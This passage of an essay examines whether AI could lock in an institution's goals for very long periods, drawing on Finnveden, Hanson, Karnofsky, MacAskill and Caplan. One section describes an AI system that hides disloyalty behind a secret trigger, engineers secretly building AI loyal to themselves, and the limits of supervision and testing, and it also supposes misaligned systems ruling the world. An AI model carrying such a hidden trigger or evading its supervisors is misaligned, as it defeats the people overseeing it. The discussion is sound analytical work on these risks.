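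Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. AI of the kind that Finnveden and colleagues describe would help solve it. In Caplan's world state, each generation of leaders still has to believe in the goal, although ignorance makes this easier, whereas in Finnveden and colleagues' account only the founders do. Both accounts depend on there being no strong outsider. Caplan also argued on Econlib (2008) that people who want a world government to prevent other global catastrophes could be making a worse one more likely.

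### A flaw in every copy

Computers can already protect stored information very well. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goal, compares them at regular intervals, and replaces any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has a probability p = 0.001 of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that at least two of the three fail together is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

or about three in a million. With daily checks, that would happen about once in 900 years. With five copies it would happen about once in 270,000 years, and with seven about once in 80 million years. A modest number of extra copies therefore gives an enormous gain in safety.

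This calculation is correct only if the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance at each check that a single flaw has corrupted all the copies. The scheme then fails about once in 270 years, and adding copies does not help. Finnveden and colleagues accept that independence is a reasonable assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting the computer. They propose keeping the copies far apart, which protects against meteors but not against a flaw in software that every copy runs. Error correction will also preserve any mistake in how the founders described their goal.

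A more difficult problem is that an AI system has to learn in order to act, and what it learns could change its goals. If the goals were stored in a separate file that learning didn't alter, protecting that file would be nearly enough. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI system's may be too. Error correction wouldn't detect a change caused by learning, because the hardware would have worked correctly.

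Finnveden and colleagues mostly assume this harder case and suggest ways to manage it. The institution could often reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. Less experienced systems, which have had less opportunity to drift, could supervise any system that needed long experience. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of a system, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agreed. If they disagreed, it could choose a safe option and avoid the question in future. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

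These precautions make random changes much less dangerous, but they are weaker against a tendency that all the systems share, because the supervisors may well be copies of the system they supervise and have the same blind spot. Tests can also miss a disloyal system, which the paper illustrates with factoring. Multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy, but finding them from the product alone is practically impossible. A disloyal system could therefore plan to misbehave only when shown the factors of a particular number, and testers who did not know the factors could never set it off. The paper suggests supervising systems whenever they meet an unprecedented input, and using tools that read their reasoning directly. It argues that an institution willing to pay for such transparency could probably get it, but treats this conclusion as quite uncertain.

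Rulers also depend on whoever builds the AI. Finnveden and colleagues note that the designer of an AI system should have great influence over its goals, but a ruler usually isn't the designer. If his engineers secretly made the system loyal to themselves, comparing it with the original version later wouldn't reveal the problem, because the original would have the same loyalty. He could hire a second team to inspect the first team's work, as Chinese emperors set one office to watch another, but the two teams could collude, as Chinese officials did. The risk would be greatest at the founding and would return with each major redesign.

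This is a serious objection to the idea that a particular ruler could lock in his own wishes, but a weaker one to lock-in itself, because the engineers' goals could last just as long as the ruler's. Similarly, Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people deploy powerful AI without solving alignment, misaligned systems will end up ruling the world, which would not bring back the ordinary rise and fall of governments.

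### Decay, competition and changes of mind

Robin Hanson doubts that large systems can avoid decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* he compares governments with old software. Programmers keep adding features and adapting a program to new machines, so once separate parts come to depend on one another. Each further change then takes more work, and the program becomes rigid. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but the owners eventually discard nearly every large program and write a new one. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, although the emperor Justinian managed to simplify Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly, and industries dominated by a few firms innovate less.

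Hanson asks, without claiming to know, whether global governance would be more like an open market, which renews itself, or like a single ageing firm. His comparison is more convincing as a warning about poor performance than about collapse, because software users can switch to another program and customers can leave a failing firm, but a world government has no competitor to replace it. If Caplan is right that totalitarian regimes were most secure when they performed worst, a world government could decay for a very long time without falling.

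Decay could still end a government that became too complex to repair a fault in its own defences. Resetting individual AI systems would help only partly, because it would not simplify the laws and procedures built up around them. A government that changed nothing would avoid the constant changes that make software decay, but would be less able to deal with anything new. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson also suggests that the weakness of past governments may have been useful, because it left room for cultures to compete. Stronger governance could let a society drift further into dysfunction, or could correct the drift if those in charge had adaptive goals.

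In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the less certain parts of his case that this century may be the most important in history. He thinks technology could remove several causes of change, including ageing, generational turnover, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to monitor their subjects. He is much less sure that it could end competition between societies, because advanced governments could still attack one another.

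Karnofsky suggests that competition might end if, for example, one government gained an overwhelming lead in technology, or the major powers divided up the galaxy and committed themselves to the borders. If neither happens, competition could make the future fairly predictable, because hard-working, ambitious and aggressive beings would spread at the expense of the others. He attributes a version of this view, in which nearly everyone would work almost all the time just to survive, to a critique on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* objected that several immortal institutions with conflicting values would still face natural selection. In that case no ruler would have chosen the outcome, and the rulers' values might all die out.

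Karnofsky argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, as do Finnveden and colleagues. If an open society has a small chance each year of becoming locked in, and a locked-in society never opens up again, lock-in is almost certain eventually. At 0.1 per cent a year, the probability of lock-in within a thousand years is 63 per cent. But this assumes that lock-in is permanent, which is the point in dispute. If locked-in societies opened up at the same rate, the world would be open about half the time in the long run.

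Rulers may also change their goals willingly, as Deng and Gorbachev did. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they could not later change. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might reflect and give up power, but thinks he would more likely entrench himself. He points out that rulers from Elizabeth I to Pol Pot suppressed rival beliefs, and that a dictator need never listen to an opposing argument. Future technology might let a zealot edit his own mind to make his faith unshakeable.

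The historical examples show that rulers want to keep power, but not that they want to bind themselves. If the AI obeys the ruler's current wishes, the state's goals will change whenever he changes his mind. He could prevent this by having the AI enforce a fixed constitution, but he would then have to give up control of his own state. A dying ruler might gladly accept this, but one who expected to live for thousands of years would have less reason to.

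### Attack, defence and the distance between stars

A power that dominated the whole Earth would have few outside threats left. Finnveden and colleagues name alien civilisations as the main one, since these might be stronger, but expect no contact with them for billions of years. Their main worry about threats from within is cybersecurity, because a hack that would cause only local damage in a divided world might spread everywhere in a centralised one. They also note that people who escaped into space could found a rival civilisation and later threaten the dominant power.

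MacAskill argues that lasting control would not require a single dominant power. Castles and trenches made some situations on Earth defence-dominant, meaning that territory was much easier to hold than to conquer, until attackers found ways to overcome them. If star systems were permanently easy to defend, whoever got each one first could keep it for good. Space might first be divided by a race, an auction or a formal allocation, and later trade could change the division, but those who were strong or rich at the start would have a lasting advantage. The division could happen early, because a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

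Nobody knows whether star systems would be easy to defend. A defender could draw on the energy of a whole star, while an attacker would cross an enormous distance and rely on information that was years old. But a weapon launched from the nearest star at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about 16 days after the light from its launch, so the defender would have little warning. Karnofsky says only that space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack.

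Interstellar distances would also bring back the message delays that the telegraph nearly eliminated on Earth. The nearest star beyond the Sun is just over four light-years away, so a question and its answer would take more than eight years. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so an exchange between opposite edges would take about 200,000 years. No capital could govern at such distances by sending orders, so settlements could act together only if they had left with the same goals and kept them.

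Finnveden and colleagues think this is possible. A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could stay within a few neighbouring star systems. One that spread farther could give every expedition the same stable goals and fixed rules for settling differences when branches met again.

The reliability they need rises with the number of settlements. If each of 1,000 settlements had a one-in-a-million chance per year of changing its goals, one would do so about every thousand years. The others would learn of it only years later, and if star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill supposes, they could do little to bring it back.
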